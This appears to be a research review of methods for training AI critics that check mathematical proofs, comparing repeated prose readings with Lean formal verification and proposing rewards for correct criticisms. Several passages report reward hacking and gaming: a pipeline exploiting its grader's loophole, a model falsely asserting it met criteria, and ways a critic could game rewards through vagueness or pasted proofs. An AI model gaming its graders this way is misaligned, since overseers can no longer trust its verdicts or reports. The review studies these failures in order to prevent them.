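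They tested three versions. In the simple version, the critic reads the whole proof several times. The vertical version splits the proof into short passages, and the critic examines each closely. In the progressive version, the critic reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error, so three rounds take at most seven readings. The progressive version was the most accurate for the compute it used.

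With GPT-5-mini on IMO-GradingBench, the progressive method rejected 81.6% of flawed proofs, compared with about 66% for a single reading. It accepted 85.0% of correct proofs, down from 91.7%.

Some of that loss reflects mistakes in the human grades, which are the usual standard for critics. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that human graders had passed and the method had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed, nine pointed to a minor error, and only two were baseless. But 18 of 20 rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, were baseless. Under a pessimistic rule, one invented fault is enough to reject a proof, so the rule suits only critics that seldom invent faults or are backed by a meta-verifier.

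The method also uses many more tokens. On IMO 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 when it answered directly, using about 129,000 tokens. When it revised its proofs until they passed twelve simple readings, it scored 17 and used 1.31 million. With the progressive method it scored 22 and used 985,000, nearly eight times as many as when it answered directly. With only six problems these scores are noisy, and on one problem the direct answer was better than either revised one.

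### Shared blind spots

These gains depend on the readings missing flaws independently. The 30% in the example above could mean that the critic has a 30% chance of noticing each flaw on every reading, or that it always notices the same 30% of flaws and never notices the rest. In the second case, extra readings would catch nothing new. A model that judges its own proofs, or those of a closely related model, may be closer to the second case, because whatever led it to write a bad step can also make the step look right.

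There is some evidence of this. *QED* (2026), a system for research problems, first used the same model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker often missed subtle flaws, so the developers switched to a more independent one, though they observed this during development and not in a controlled comparison. Dang and colleagues discuss a more striking case, an earlier pipeline in which Gemini revised a proof until the pipeline's own grader accepted it. On 28 of 30 olympiad-level problems, the pipeline produced a solution that its grader gave full marks five times in a row. A grader with a reference solution judged most of these solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the failure to a loophole in the instructions for the pipeline's grader, so the cause was partly a badly written prompt and not purely a shared gap in mathematical knowledge.

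Training against a judge can create such failures where none existed, since it reinforces whatever the judge overrates. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small model judged answers to grade-school word problems, and its scores supplied the reward. The scores climbed sharply while accuracy on the test set peaked early, even though the judge was given the right answer. Penalizing drift from the original model prevented the worst of this. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model rewarded for satisfying written criteria learned to assert that it had satisfied them, even when the requested derivation was missing. When the responses with such assertions were graded again, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Neither experiment involved olympiad-level proofs, and both judges may have been easier to fool than a trained critic.

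Moshkov and colleagues provide the best test on hard proofs, because official graders marked the same work. Their critic and a separate jury of models both estimated a total of about 32 points, compared with the official 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the graders gave one point each, and the team attributes it to a "shared blind spot" of model judges. The models must still have given the two proofs only about 4 of 14 points in total, so they recognized that both were poor.

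Repeated checking partly limits the problem. Pessimistic verification raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% in Kong and colleagues' experiment, and by about 16 points in Huang and colleagues', so the readings don't all miss the same flaws. Both experiments used human labels. Pessimistic verification still missed 15% to 18% of the flawed proofs, and more readings by the same model may never find those errors.

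Changing what the critic sees can help with those. Dang and colleagues extract the claims that a doubtful proof depends on and give each claim and its negation to fresh copies of the model that have not read the proof. If a copy proves the negation, it exposes the flaw. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, their system scored 87.6% on the same 30 problems, according to an automated grader with reference solutions, and cost about $9 per problem.

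Using a different model as the critic may also help. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff et al., 2026) tested a system of many cooperating agents on 300 theorems from computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash each wrote a proof, and the system had to choose one. When it relied on Pro's own checker, 64.7% of its choices were correct. When Flash critiqued Pro's proof eight times and the system kept the proof if at least five critiques approved it, 71.0% of its choices were correct. Either model's proofs alone would have scored at most 55.0%. The two checkers differed in more than the underlying model, so using a different model may explain only part of the gain.

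Human spot checks are the remaining safeguard, but their value depends on which proofs are checked. DeepSeek's labelling procedure can send experts the proofs on which its models disagree. If the models all miss the same error, they agree and the proof is labelled 1, so experts should also grade a random sample of the proofs labelled 1. If 5% of those labels were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. That would reveal the problem but not identify the wrong labels outside the sample.

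### Formal checks beside prose critics

A proof assistant can supply evidence that does not depend on a model's judgement of the argument, and some systems use such evidence alongside prose critics. In Stellar Colosseum, Lin and colleagues treat formal checks and test runs, where available, as further evidence about a prose proof. In the final review, one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve. Their clearest measurement of the effect of outside checks comes from programming, where letting the system compile and run its code raised the number of solved problems from 213 to 218 out of 222.

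*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check a model's reasoning while it is still in progress. The model writes in prose and calls a tool at each critical step. The system translates the step into Lean, then back into English to compare the meanings. A prover then tries to prove the Lean statement and its negation in parallel. The model receives the result (proved, refuted or unsettled) and continues, tries another approach or proceeds with caution. The system stores proved steps and can supply them as assumptions for later ones.

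With DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME from 50.0% to 70.0%. When the system wrote five solutions and a learned reward model chose among them, accuracy reached 80.0%, so Lean and the reward model seem to complement each other. But these scores measure only final answers. In an audit, the prover found proofs for 76% of the formalized AIME steps, and people judged 80% of the translations faithful. Geometry was the most common subject among the steps that Lean could neither prove nor refute. With translations this uncertain, it makes sense to treat Lean's result as advice to the model.

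*Magenta* (2026) gives Lean a larger role but still relies on learned judges. One decides whether the Lean statement matches the question, and another decides whether a failed proof needs new mathematics or only a repair to the code. *Magenta* calls its guarantee "soft" because a model, not the kernel, checks that the statement matches the question.

HERMES and Stellar Colosseum use these checks to solve problems, not to train critics. A training pipeline could add Lean to DeepSeek's labelling procedure. After the prose readings, a prover would test the disputed steps and a random sample of the undisputed ones. Refuting a faithful translation of a step would override any number of approving readings, which more readings by the same critic cannot do. The translator should come from a different model family than the critic, or it may miss the same errors and unintentionally correct them in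 translation.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not run a control in which a model labels LeanPRM's own proofs. Such a control would be a weak test if the model read each proof only once. The formal labels should be compared with labels from the best prose procedure that uses the same resources, including repeated readings and meta-verification. Both critics should start from the same model and use the same reward, label format and number of updates, with several training runs each. The labelling model should not be a Claude model, since Claude wrote the proofs. Human work should also count as a resource, since DeepSeek's procedure began with expert grades and LeanPRM's with theorems that other people had already stated in Lean.

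If both critics train only on proofs that passed LeanPRM's filtering, the comparison isolates the quality of the labels but hides the main advantage of labeling in prose, which is that it also works on proofs Lean cannot label. A second comparison should give each method the same budget and let it label whatever proofs it can. Mathematicians would grade the test proofs and recheck any specific error a critic reports in a proof they had passed.

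A critic's accuracy on a fixed test would not reveal failures that appear only when a prover is trained against it. The experiment should also train one prover against each critic and have mathematicians grade the proofs that each critic accepts. Critics trained on formal labels might do better in this comparison, because those labels can identify errors that every model judge overlooks. But these critics are still language models, and a prover can learn to exploit their mistakes too.

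## Does a formal verdict train the explanation or only the verdict?

A formal verdict directly trains only the critic's verdict. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues require LeanPRM's critic to write out its reasoning, but the content of that reasoning does not affect the reward.

Suppose step 3 of a proof claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. One critic flags step 3 because the claim fails at n = 40, where the value is 1681 = 41². Another flags step 3 but says the claim fails at n = 39, where the value is 1601, which is prime. Both critics correctly locate the first error, so both earn full marks.

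Group relative policy optimization then reinforces the two explanations equally. If three of eight responses cite n = 40, three cite n = 39 and two accept the proof, the average reward is 0.75, and all six responses that flag step 3 get an advantage of +0.58. Training makes every word in those six responses more likely, including the false counterexample.

A wrong reason can also lead a reader to reject a correct verdict. Someone who checks n = 39 will find a prime number and may conclude that the critic is mistaken and the proof is fine.

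Verdict-only rewards are also still used outside mathematics. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a model that judges the work of coding agents receives +1 when its yes-or-no verdict agrees with the unit tests and −1 when it doesn't. This rule applies to the 91.3% of the training data that had test results but no written reasoning.

### How often is the reason wrong?

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to criticize two answers to the same request and choose the better one. They counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with a human's critique of the same answers. Correct choices came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B critic. Some of these critiques may have made valid points that the human missed.

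The team's explanation is that a model can easily guess right when there are only two answers. On MATH-500, where a model has to produce a specific answer, right answers seldom came with wrong reasoning, though ProcessBench found many more such cases on olympiad problems. LeanPRM's task falls between a two-way choice and a specific answer in how easy it is to guess. A blind guess at the labels of a long proof rarely succeeds, but a critic could learn which steps look suspicious without learning what is wrong with them. All five tests that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran score labels or verdicts, so none would detect this.

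A test can detect it only with a record of the real fault. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects such records in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts located or described the errors in long solutions, and a Claude model judged whether a critic had found the same error. The table gives the best score by any model. The two columns use different measures, so only large differences between them are informative.

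| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Finding the expert's error |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem-based questions | 0.87 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with a right verdict and a wrong reason | not tested | 40% |

The last row is the closest to the n = 39 critic. It covers 294 arguments that correctly classify a program as working or broken but misidentify the errors. The model has to explain what is wrong with each argument, which human programmers did only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts often disagreed, so some of these items may be ambiguous. The confidence interval printed for the 40% result, 74% to 87%, is evidently copied from the medical questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should do better.

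A meta-verifier has the same job, and a reference explanation makes it much easier. On 49 examples, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged critiques correctly 73% of the time unaided and 92% of the time when it compared them with the main points of a human critique. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human explanations into separate points and measured the share that a model also made. They trained judges to compare answers to general, coding and science questions. When the reward depended only on the judge's choice, this share fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. The proportion of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Vague reasons received the same reward as careful ones, so the judge stopped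 checking details.

When the team multiplied the reward for the choice by a score for the reasons, the share of human points rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The choices also improved, with the larger model averaging 84.6% on two outside tests, compared with 80.3% for verdict-only training. Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the model then made choices that contradicted them.

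These gains depended on human explanations, which are expensive. One older way to get explanations is to have people insert errors deliberately, so that they can also describe them. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics on code with bugs inserted this way. LeanPRM's mistakes are genuine, and nobody has written an explanation of each one. A reward could use the corpus's error classes instead, but many of them are doubtful.

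### Explanations that contain the verdict

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to tie a model's explanation to a verifier's verdict during training. Their models are small, either GPT-2 or transformers of similar or smaller size. Each writes an explanation followed by a structured claim, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activations, averaged over the words of the explanation, and tries to predict the verdict. The training loss is

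L = L_text + λ₁ L_claim + λ₂ L_classifier

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next word, L_claim is the loss on the structured claim, and L_classifier penalizes the model when the classifier cannot recover the verdict from the explanation. If the classifier succeeds, the verdict is "decodable" from the explanation.

| Setting | What the experiment measured | With the classifier loss | Without |
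|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial examples | How often swapping the explanation's activations changed the claim | 73–89% | 31% |
| Short Lean proofs | Whether the classifier recovered Lean's verdict | 100% | 49–51% |
| Go positions | Whether it recovered the win rate, in ten bands | 81.1% | 25.1% |
| Programs | How well it recovered twelve properties of the code | 98.6% | 28.6% |
| Fact checking, trained from scratch | How often the prediction followed swapped evidence | 39% | 34% |

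The Lean experiment used 1,000 training examples made from six simple theorem templates. Its most informative test paired correct proofs with explanations of why a proof fails, and broken proofs with explanations of why one succeeds. The classifier that read the explanation followed it every time, and its verdict matched the proof in only 1% of cases. The explanation therefore contained the verdict but did not have to describe the proof it accompanied.

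In the program experiment, for example, the model correctly put O(n²) in its structured claim about selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. But its prose described adding up a list in a single pass and gave the time as O(n). In a controlled rerun, the classifier recovered the verdict perfectly, yet the prose stated the right time complexity in only about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible classes.

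Raising the weight of the classifier loss from 1 to 10,000 made no difference because the classifier was already perfect after one pass through the data. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 instead of a randomly initialized one didn't help either.

Ananthula and Kumarappan disclose that they deliberately trained the model on programs paired with mismatched explanations, so it learned to write wrong explanations. The experiment therefore shows only that the classifier loss failed to correct the problem, not that training on verdicts causes it. It also tested only whether the explanations described the right program. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, which is a stronger claim that the experiment did not test.

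As a remedy, Ananthula and Kumarappan propose reinforcement learning that rewards the text itself for agreeing with a verifier. LeanPRM already uses reinforcement learning, and its updates reach every word of the critic's reasoning. But the reward can favour n = 40 over n = 39 only if it depends on whether the stated reason is true.

### Criticisms that a machine can check

Lean can settle the disagreement about the two counterexamples in two lines:

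```lean
example : ¬ Nat.Prime (40^2 + 40 + 41) := by norm_num
example : Nat.Prime (39^2 + 39 + 41) := by norm_num
```

Lean accepts both. The line about 40 confirms one critic's reason, and the line about 39 refutes the other's. Several other kinds of criticism also have a formal version:

| Criticism | What a machine can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | The named object meets the assumptions and violates the claim. | 40² + 40 + 41 is not prime. |
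| False claim | The claim's negation has a proof. | Some n gives a composite number. |
| Missing hypothesis | Without it, some object meets the other hypotheses and violates the conclusion. | The proof infers a = b from ac = bc, but a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 is possible. |
| Missing case | Some object meets the hypotheses but belongs to none of the cases. | The proof treats n > 0 and n < 0, but not n = 0. |
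| Proposed repair | The replacement step follows from the earlier steps. | Write b = 2m instead of b = 2k. |

A missing case shows that the argument is incomplete, even if the theorem is true. A repair that compiles shows only that the new step is sound, so a critic could "repair" a step that was already correct. These results count only if the translation is faithful, as with the FaithSieve system of Wang and colleagues.

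Models can learn to produce this kind of evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, started from 321,929 theorems with Lean proofs and removed hypotheses to create 575,039 statements that might be false. If a theorem derives C from H₁ and H₂, then removing H₁ gives the task of proving

∃ x, H₂(x) ∧ ¬C(x)

A proof of this statement shows that the theorem needs H₁. Any such x must also violate H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would imply C(x). The team therefore rewarded partial progress, giving 0.2 for a proof that something violates H₁ and 0.8 for a proof of the full statement. First-attempt success on held-out problems reached about 49%, compared with 43% when only the full statement counted. Some of the removed hypotheses may have been unnecessary, in which case no counterexample exists and 100% success is impossible.

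Given 3,000 statements taken from reasoning steps, the trained models refuted 213 on the first attempt, compared with 144 for the best existing provers. The number of false statements in that set is unknown, so success rates can't be calculated from these counts.

This method can reward a critic for a counterexample that the proof doesn't use. One model proposes a counterexample in prose and another writes the formal proof, but Lean checks only that some counterexample exists. Li and colleagues found that their 7B prover often did not use the proposed counterexample. If the critic writes n = 39 and the prover uses n = 40, the critic still gets credit. Putting the critic's number into the formal statement, as in the two lines of Lean above, prevents this.

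### A reward for the reason

One possible reward multiplies LeanPRM's existing reward R by a score C for the criticism:

```
reward = R × C
```

C is 1 if Lean proves the criticism, 0 if Lean refutes it, and 0.5 if it does neither. C is also 1 if the critic accepts the proof, because there is then no criticism to check. In the earlier group of eight responses, the three that cite n = 40 now earn 1, and the other five earn 0. The average is 0.375, so the correct explanations get an advantage of +1.29 and the others get −0.77.

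This formula also rewards vagueness. A critic whose counterexamples are right 40% of the time would average 0.4 by naming one, but would earn 0.5 by writing only that step 3 is unjustified. Lowering the 0.5 would discourage this, but it would also penalize good criticisms that have no formal version.

A critic could also make claims that are true but irrelevant. If step 3 covers only n < 40, the failure at n = 40 is real but is not an objection to the proof. The pipeline should therefore take the step's claim and assumptions from the proof and let the critic supply only the counterexample. Lean would then reject 40 because it does not satisfy n < 40.

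Another trick is to list every number from 0 to 100 and rely on one being right. Wang, Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with human critiques. Scoring a model by the share of human points it covered tended to lead to reward hacking, so they used a measure that also penalizes extra points. The pipeline could allow only one counterexample or require every listed counterexample to pass.

The translator can also hide the critic's errors. A model that silently corrects an exponent in a proof may also correct 39 to 40 in a criticism. For simple objects, a program can avoid this by copying the critic's number directly into the Lean statement.

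Even with these precautions, a true criticism may be trivial. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), which trains networks to explain formal certificates in English, makes a similar distinction. An explanation is sound if the certificate supports every factual claim in it, so any path it mentions must be in the certificate. How much to include is an editorial judgement that the model learns from examples.

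Checking criticisms could also correct the labels. Suppose a silent repair has led a pipeline to label the false factorization of the cubic as correct. A critic that refutes the factorization at x = 0 would get no reward under the formula above, because R is 0, even though Lean can confirm the refutation. If a confirmed refutation of a faithfully translated step overrode the label, the critic would be rewarded.

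### Rewarding the revision

Another way to score a critique is to give it to a second model and check whether its revision is better than the original answer. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) samples n revised answers after each critique and estimates the critique's quality from how many are correct. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm, sends the feedback to a frozen model and treats feedback that produces no visible improvement as neutral.

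*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gives the critic more reward for the same improvement when the draft is already good. It weights each small improvement at score s by 1/(1 − s + η), where η is a constant. If η is negligible, improving a draft from 0.10 to 0.15 earns ln(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06, while improving one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns ln(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69. This encourages the critic to look for subtle flaws in nearly correct work, which are also the flaws most likely to survive in a long proof.

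The closest link to proof assistants is in a paper on programming. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its critic from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, but never runs Lean. The critic lists what a program must do, what the current draft lacks and which edge cases need attention. Its reward depends partly on the form and content of the critique and partly on whether a separate coding model's revision does better on tests.

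On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench V6, the coding model solved 20.6% on its own, 39.4% with SCOPE's critic and 36.6% with Reflexion, an existing feedback method. In the example Zhang and colleagues describe, Reflexion's feedback came from a different model. SCOPE's 2.8-point lead over Reflexion may therefore come from SCOPE's starting model or the format of its critiques, not from the reward.

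Judging a critic only by the revisions it prompts can distort its verdicts. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that some critics trained this way became too conservative and encouraged the model they critiqued to keep its answers. Others became too aggressive, which helped fix wrong answers but put correct ones at risk. A separate reward for the verdict should help, and *ProCrit* includes one.

None of these systems rewards a critique of a prose proof by whether the revised proof passes Lean. Such a reward would not reliably detect wrong reasons. A model told that the claim about n² + n + 41 fails at n = 40 could restrict it to n < 40, and a model told that it fails at n = 39 could restrict it to n < 39. Both restricted claims are true and provable in Lean, so the two critics would again earn the same reward. Keeping the theorem fixed would stop the model from weakening the theorem, but this claim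 is an intermediate step, and the weaker version may be enough for the rest of the proof.

A strong reviser might also fix the proof without the critique. If it succeeds in six of eight attempts with a critique and five of eight without one, the critique should get credit for at most the one extra success, and with so few attempts even that could be chance. The critic could also paste a complete new proof into its critique. The reviser would copy it, Lean would accept it, and the critic would receive the full reward without having identified the original error. Limiting the critique's length would make this harder, as would requiring the revision to keep every step the critic had not flagged.

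## Which correct criticisms cannot be checked formally, and what do they do to training?

Lean can confirm that a counterexample works or that a proof has left out a case. Many correct criticisms give it nothing of that kind to confirm, for one of three reasons:

| Why Lean cannot confirm the criticism | Example | Would better tools help? |
|---|---|---|
| No formal statement captures it. | "The proof gives no idea why the theorem is true." | No |
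| The library cannot yet express it. | "This theorem about curved spaces does not apply here." | Yes |
| The formal version loses the point. | "The claim is true, but the reason given does not support it." | Stronger provers can make this worse. |

Gaps in the mathematics that formal systems cover should matter less over time. Mao and colleagues left out a few propositions from Book III of the *Elements* because their formal system could not express them, and richer systems will close such gaps. But DeDeo and Duede (2026) point out in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that early choices become hard to change as a library grows, because each new definition has to fit everything already there. Someone who formalizes a proof may have to replace its concepts with the library's, and an objection to one of the original concepts then has no formal version.

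### True but unjustified steps

In logic, "A implies B" is false only if A is true and B is false. If B is a theorem, the implication holds whatever A says. Suppose a proof contains the step "Since n is prime, n² + n is even." The number n² + n equals n(n + 1), a product of two neighbouring numbers, so it is even for every n. Lean accepts the step:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime n) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
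  have h2 : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h2]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The code never uses h, the assumption that n is prime. A good reader would object that primality is irrelevant to the conclusion, but Lean accepts the step.

DeDeo and Duede discuss a less obvious case, a flawed version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. In outline:

1. Suppose N is the largest prime.
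2. Let M = 1 × 2 × … × N + 1.
3. No number from 2 to N divides M.
4. Therefore M is prime.
5. M is larger than N, which is a contradiction.

They reject step 4, because a number can pass the test in step 3 without being prime. For N = 5, M is 121, which is 11². The correct proof concludes only that M has some prime factor larger than N. DeDeo and Duede use the example to show that a formal proof of the theorem says nothing about the prose, but checking step 4 separately may not expose the fault either. The result depends on what the checker may use:

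| What the checker may use | Verdict on step 4 |
|---|---|
| Steps 2 and 3 | Refuted by N = 5 |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | Proved |
| Step 1 and Lean's library | Proved by citing the theorem itself |

The second verdict is correct. If M were composite it would have a prime factor smaller than itself. By step 1 that factor is at most N, and step 3 rules this out. A generous reader might supply this argument and accept step 4, since the assumption in step 1 is still in force. The third verdict is harder to defend:

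```lean
example (N : ℕ) (h : ∀ p, Nat.Prime p → p ≤ N) :
    Nat.Prime (N.factorial + 1) := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hprime⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (N + 1)
  exact absurd (h p hprime) (by omega)
```

The third line uses the library's theorem that there is a prime above any given number. That theorem contradicts h, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that M is prime.

### Restricting premises and automation

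One remedy is to let the checker use only the premises that a step cites. FoVer (Kamoi et al.) does this, so a step fails if it cites the wrong premise. This works because FoVer's steps list their premises, but ordinary prose seldom does. A "therefore" in step 4, for example, could refer to step 3 alone or to everything so far, and somebody has to decide which.

Restricting the premises also cannot catch the irrelevant reason in the first example, because the basic rules of arithmetic are enough to prove that n(n + 1) is even, and every checker needs those rules. A pipeline could delete the stated reason and retry the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the reason was unnecessary. But this test would also flag "since n is positive and even, n² is even", where "positive" is redundant but harmless.

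The other restriction is on effort. In Mao and colleagues' system PISTIS, an automatic solver gets 30 seconds for each claim, and any claim it cannot settle has to be split into smaller ones. In an optional stage, a script also tries to prove each assumption in Euclid's text with automatic tactics, and marks those it cannot prove as gaps. These assumption gaps account for 33 of the 52 gaps the team reports, and a stronger solver would probably have left fewer. The 30-second limit is meant to keep the search fast, and nothing suggests that it matches what a reader finds obvious.

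As provers get stronger, Lean's rejections become more trustworthy, but its acceptance of a step becomes weaker evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. A prover that could establish every true claim would pass every true step, including a one-line "proof" that restates the theorem. LeanPRM's rule against using automatic tactics for the main argument reduces this risk, but Lean does not enforce the rule, so enforcement depends on the models that write and review the proofs.

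The opposite extreme is to count every omission as an error, which would make most published mathematics wrong. DeDeo and Duede compare a paper by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao with its Lean version. The paper has about 13,000 words, with 17 labelled results, 67 numbered formulas and perhaps twenty definitions in prose. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations, about nine for each of those items. Much of the difference is detail that the authors could leave readers to fill in.

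Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, proposes a standard for acceptable omissions. Readers must be able to fill the gap in a reasonable amount of time, using methods from the common background of their field. Hamami's example is a textbook proof that √2 is irrational, which goes from "a² is even" to "a is even" without comment. An experienced reader sees this at once, but a beginning student has to work it out unless the book has already proved it as a lemma. The formal statement is the same for both readers, so it cannot settle whether the proof should have justified the step.

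A pipeline could imitate a particular reader by limiting the checker to the lemmas and methods that reader knows, though people would have to choose the reader. Even then, the steps that are easy for a machine differ from those that are easy for a person. A tactic can verify a fifty-term identity that nobody would check by eye, yet fail on a step that a simple picture makes clear.

### LeanPRM and ProcessBench on missing reasons

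The choice of standard probably already affects reported scores. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that lacks justification. In *ProcessBench*, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A critic trained on LeanPRM's labels is therefore likely to object too early, by ProcessBench's standard, when a solution makes a true but unsupported claim before its first real mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this is most of the reason their critic scores 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench than the critic trained on human labels.

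Their evidence comes from three checkpoints of their longer training run. They counted how often the critic placed the first error before the step that ProcessBench's annotators had marked:

| Updates completed | Flags before the annotators' step | Share of ProcessBench's 2,221 flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 532 | 158 | 7% |
| 1,282 | 236 | 11% |
| 1,332 | 379 | 17% |

The rise fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. They acknowledge that the training data also changed between checkpoints, and they give no matching count for the critic trained on human labels. The largest increase came in the last 50 updates, just after the switch to the filtered corpus. Filtering had raised the share of "unjustified assumption" among the flawed proofs from 21% to about 33%, so the critic was seeing more examples of that objection.

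Wrong labels could have the same effect. In the team's audit, 13 of 30 steps flagged as "unjustified assumption" were judged both true and adequately justified, so some early flags on ProcessBench may fall on steps that are fine by either standard. As Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say, an audit of the early flags would show which explanation is right. Mathematicians would sort the 379 steps into false, true but unsupported, and sound. Many true but unsupported steps would support the explanation by convention, and many sound ones would point to noise in LeanPRM's labels.

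Human annotators don't apply a uniform standard either. Three experts checked each ProcessBench solution, and up to two more were added until three agreed. Among the solutions to Omni-MATH problems that were kept in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. Some of these disagreements were probably about how much justification a step needs. If so, the benchmark contains fewer borderline cases than ordinary proofs do. The annotators did not record types of error, so the data don't show how many disagreements were of this kind.

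### Circular arguments and double meanings

A proof is circular if it relies on the result it is meant to establish. Lean does not let a theorem cite itself, but a prose argument that is circular in a textbook can be sound in Lean. For example, a student might find the limit of sin x / x as x approaches 0 by L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces sin x and x with their derivatives and gives cos 0 / 1 = 1. In a course that defines sine by the unit circle, the usual proof that the derivative of sin x is cos x already relies on this limit, so a teacher would reject the argument. Mathlib defines sine through the exponential function and proves the derivative formula without using the limit, so the same argument is sound there.

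To test whether a proof is circular, a pipeline needs a list of the results its author may assume. Euclid's numbered propositions provide one, since each may use only those before it, but most modern proofs come without such a list. A program can list the results that a library theorem depends on, but these reflect the library's order of proof, which may differ from the order in the course the proof was written for.

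Ambiguous wording disappears in translation, because a formal statement has only one meaning. Consider this argument: "The number 1 is bounded by a constant. If n is bounded by a constant, so is n + 1. By induction, every natural number is bounded by a constant." The conclusion is true if each number may have its own constant, and false if one constant has to serve for all of them:

```lean
example : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ C : ℕ, n ≤ C := fun n => ⟨n, le_refl n⟩
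example : ¬ ∃ C : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n ≤ C :=
  fun ⟨C, h⟩ => absurd (h (C + 1)) (by omega)
```

The induction supports only the first reading. If the author later relies on the second, the right criticism is that the phrase has changed meaning. A translator that picks the true reading for each sentence will hide this fault, but requiring one reading throughout would expose it, because the later step would fail. Bastounis and colleagues' theorem rules out a translator that can always determine whether a definition refers to anything, but a pipeline can still try several readings of a particular phrase.

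### Wrong definitions, broken promises and missing explanations

A definition can miss the concept its author had in mind, even though it cannot be false. DeDeo and Duede recount an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in Isabelle. The proof followed the prose, but no number met the project's definition of "prime", so the result applied to no numbers. Lean can provide evidence for a criticism of such a definition by proving, for instance, that 7 does not satisfy it, but a person still has to say that 7 should.

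For an established concept, a pipeline can test whether the new definition agrees with the library's. This test can also show that an objection to a definition is mistaken. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, notes that a definition of a group, a basic structure in algebra, need only require a left inverse, because the right inverse follows. A critic that complained about the missing right inverse would be wrong, and a proof in Lean could show this. A new concept has no official definition to compare with, so mathematicians try the definition on many cases. One leader of a large formalization project told DeDeo and Duede that this practice is "certainly not foolproof".

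A related criticism is that a paper proves less than it claims. For example, the introduction may state a result for every n, while the theorem covers only sufficiently large n, even if its proof is correct. If a translator also formalizes the introduction's claim, Lean may be able to find a small n for which it fails. If the claim is true but unproved, there is no such n to find, and the criticism rests on comparing the wording of the introduction with that of the theorem.

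A correct argument can also explain nothing. In early 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish formalizing Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. DeDeo and Duede quote the logician Jeremy Avigad, who called the formalization on its own "close to worthless" because nobody had doubted the result. People had joined the project to understand the mathematics better and to build libraries. Lee mentions one such benefit, which is that the human team replaced a technical part of Viazovska's argument with a more direct one. Lean can check that the replacement is correct, but not whether it is more illuminating.

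Such objections shouldn't change a step label. A proof that explains nothing may still be valid, and a critic that marked it incorrect would mislead the reader. An unsupported step is different, because it gives the reader no adequate reason to believe the conclusion.

### Do prose proofs stand for formal ones?

Philosophers disagree about whether an objection with no formal counterpart can count against a proof's correctness. They usually start from what they call the standard view, that a prose proof is correct because it corresponds to a formal proof.

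In Jody Azzouni's 2004 version, as Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) summarize it in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, a prose proof convinces mathematicians that a formal derivation exists but need not encode that derivation. This would explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct. *Interpreting Naproche* (2014) offers some support by presenting a program that automatically turns simple prose proofs into derivations. On Azzouni's view, an objection that does not affect the derivation, such as that the proof lacks insight, is not about correctness. An unsupported step is still a fault if it leaves readers unable to tell that a derivation exists.

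*Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2019) defends the related view that judging a proof correct amounts to judging that a formal derivation exists. A correct proof can be turned into one "with enough work", but a critic must decide how much work to allow. Weatherall and Wolfson report that Avigad would allow filling gaps and correcting errors. Without some limit, the flawed version of Euclid's proof would pass, since the theorem is true and somebody could repair the argument.

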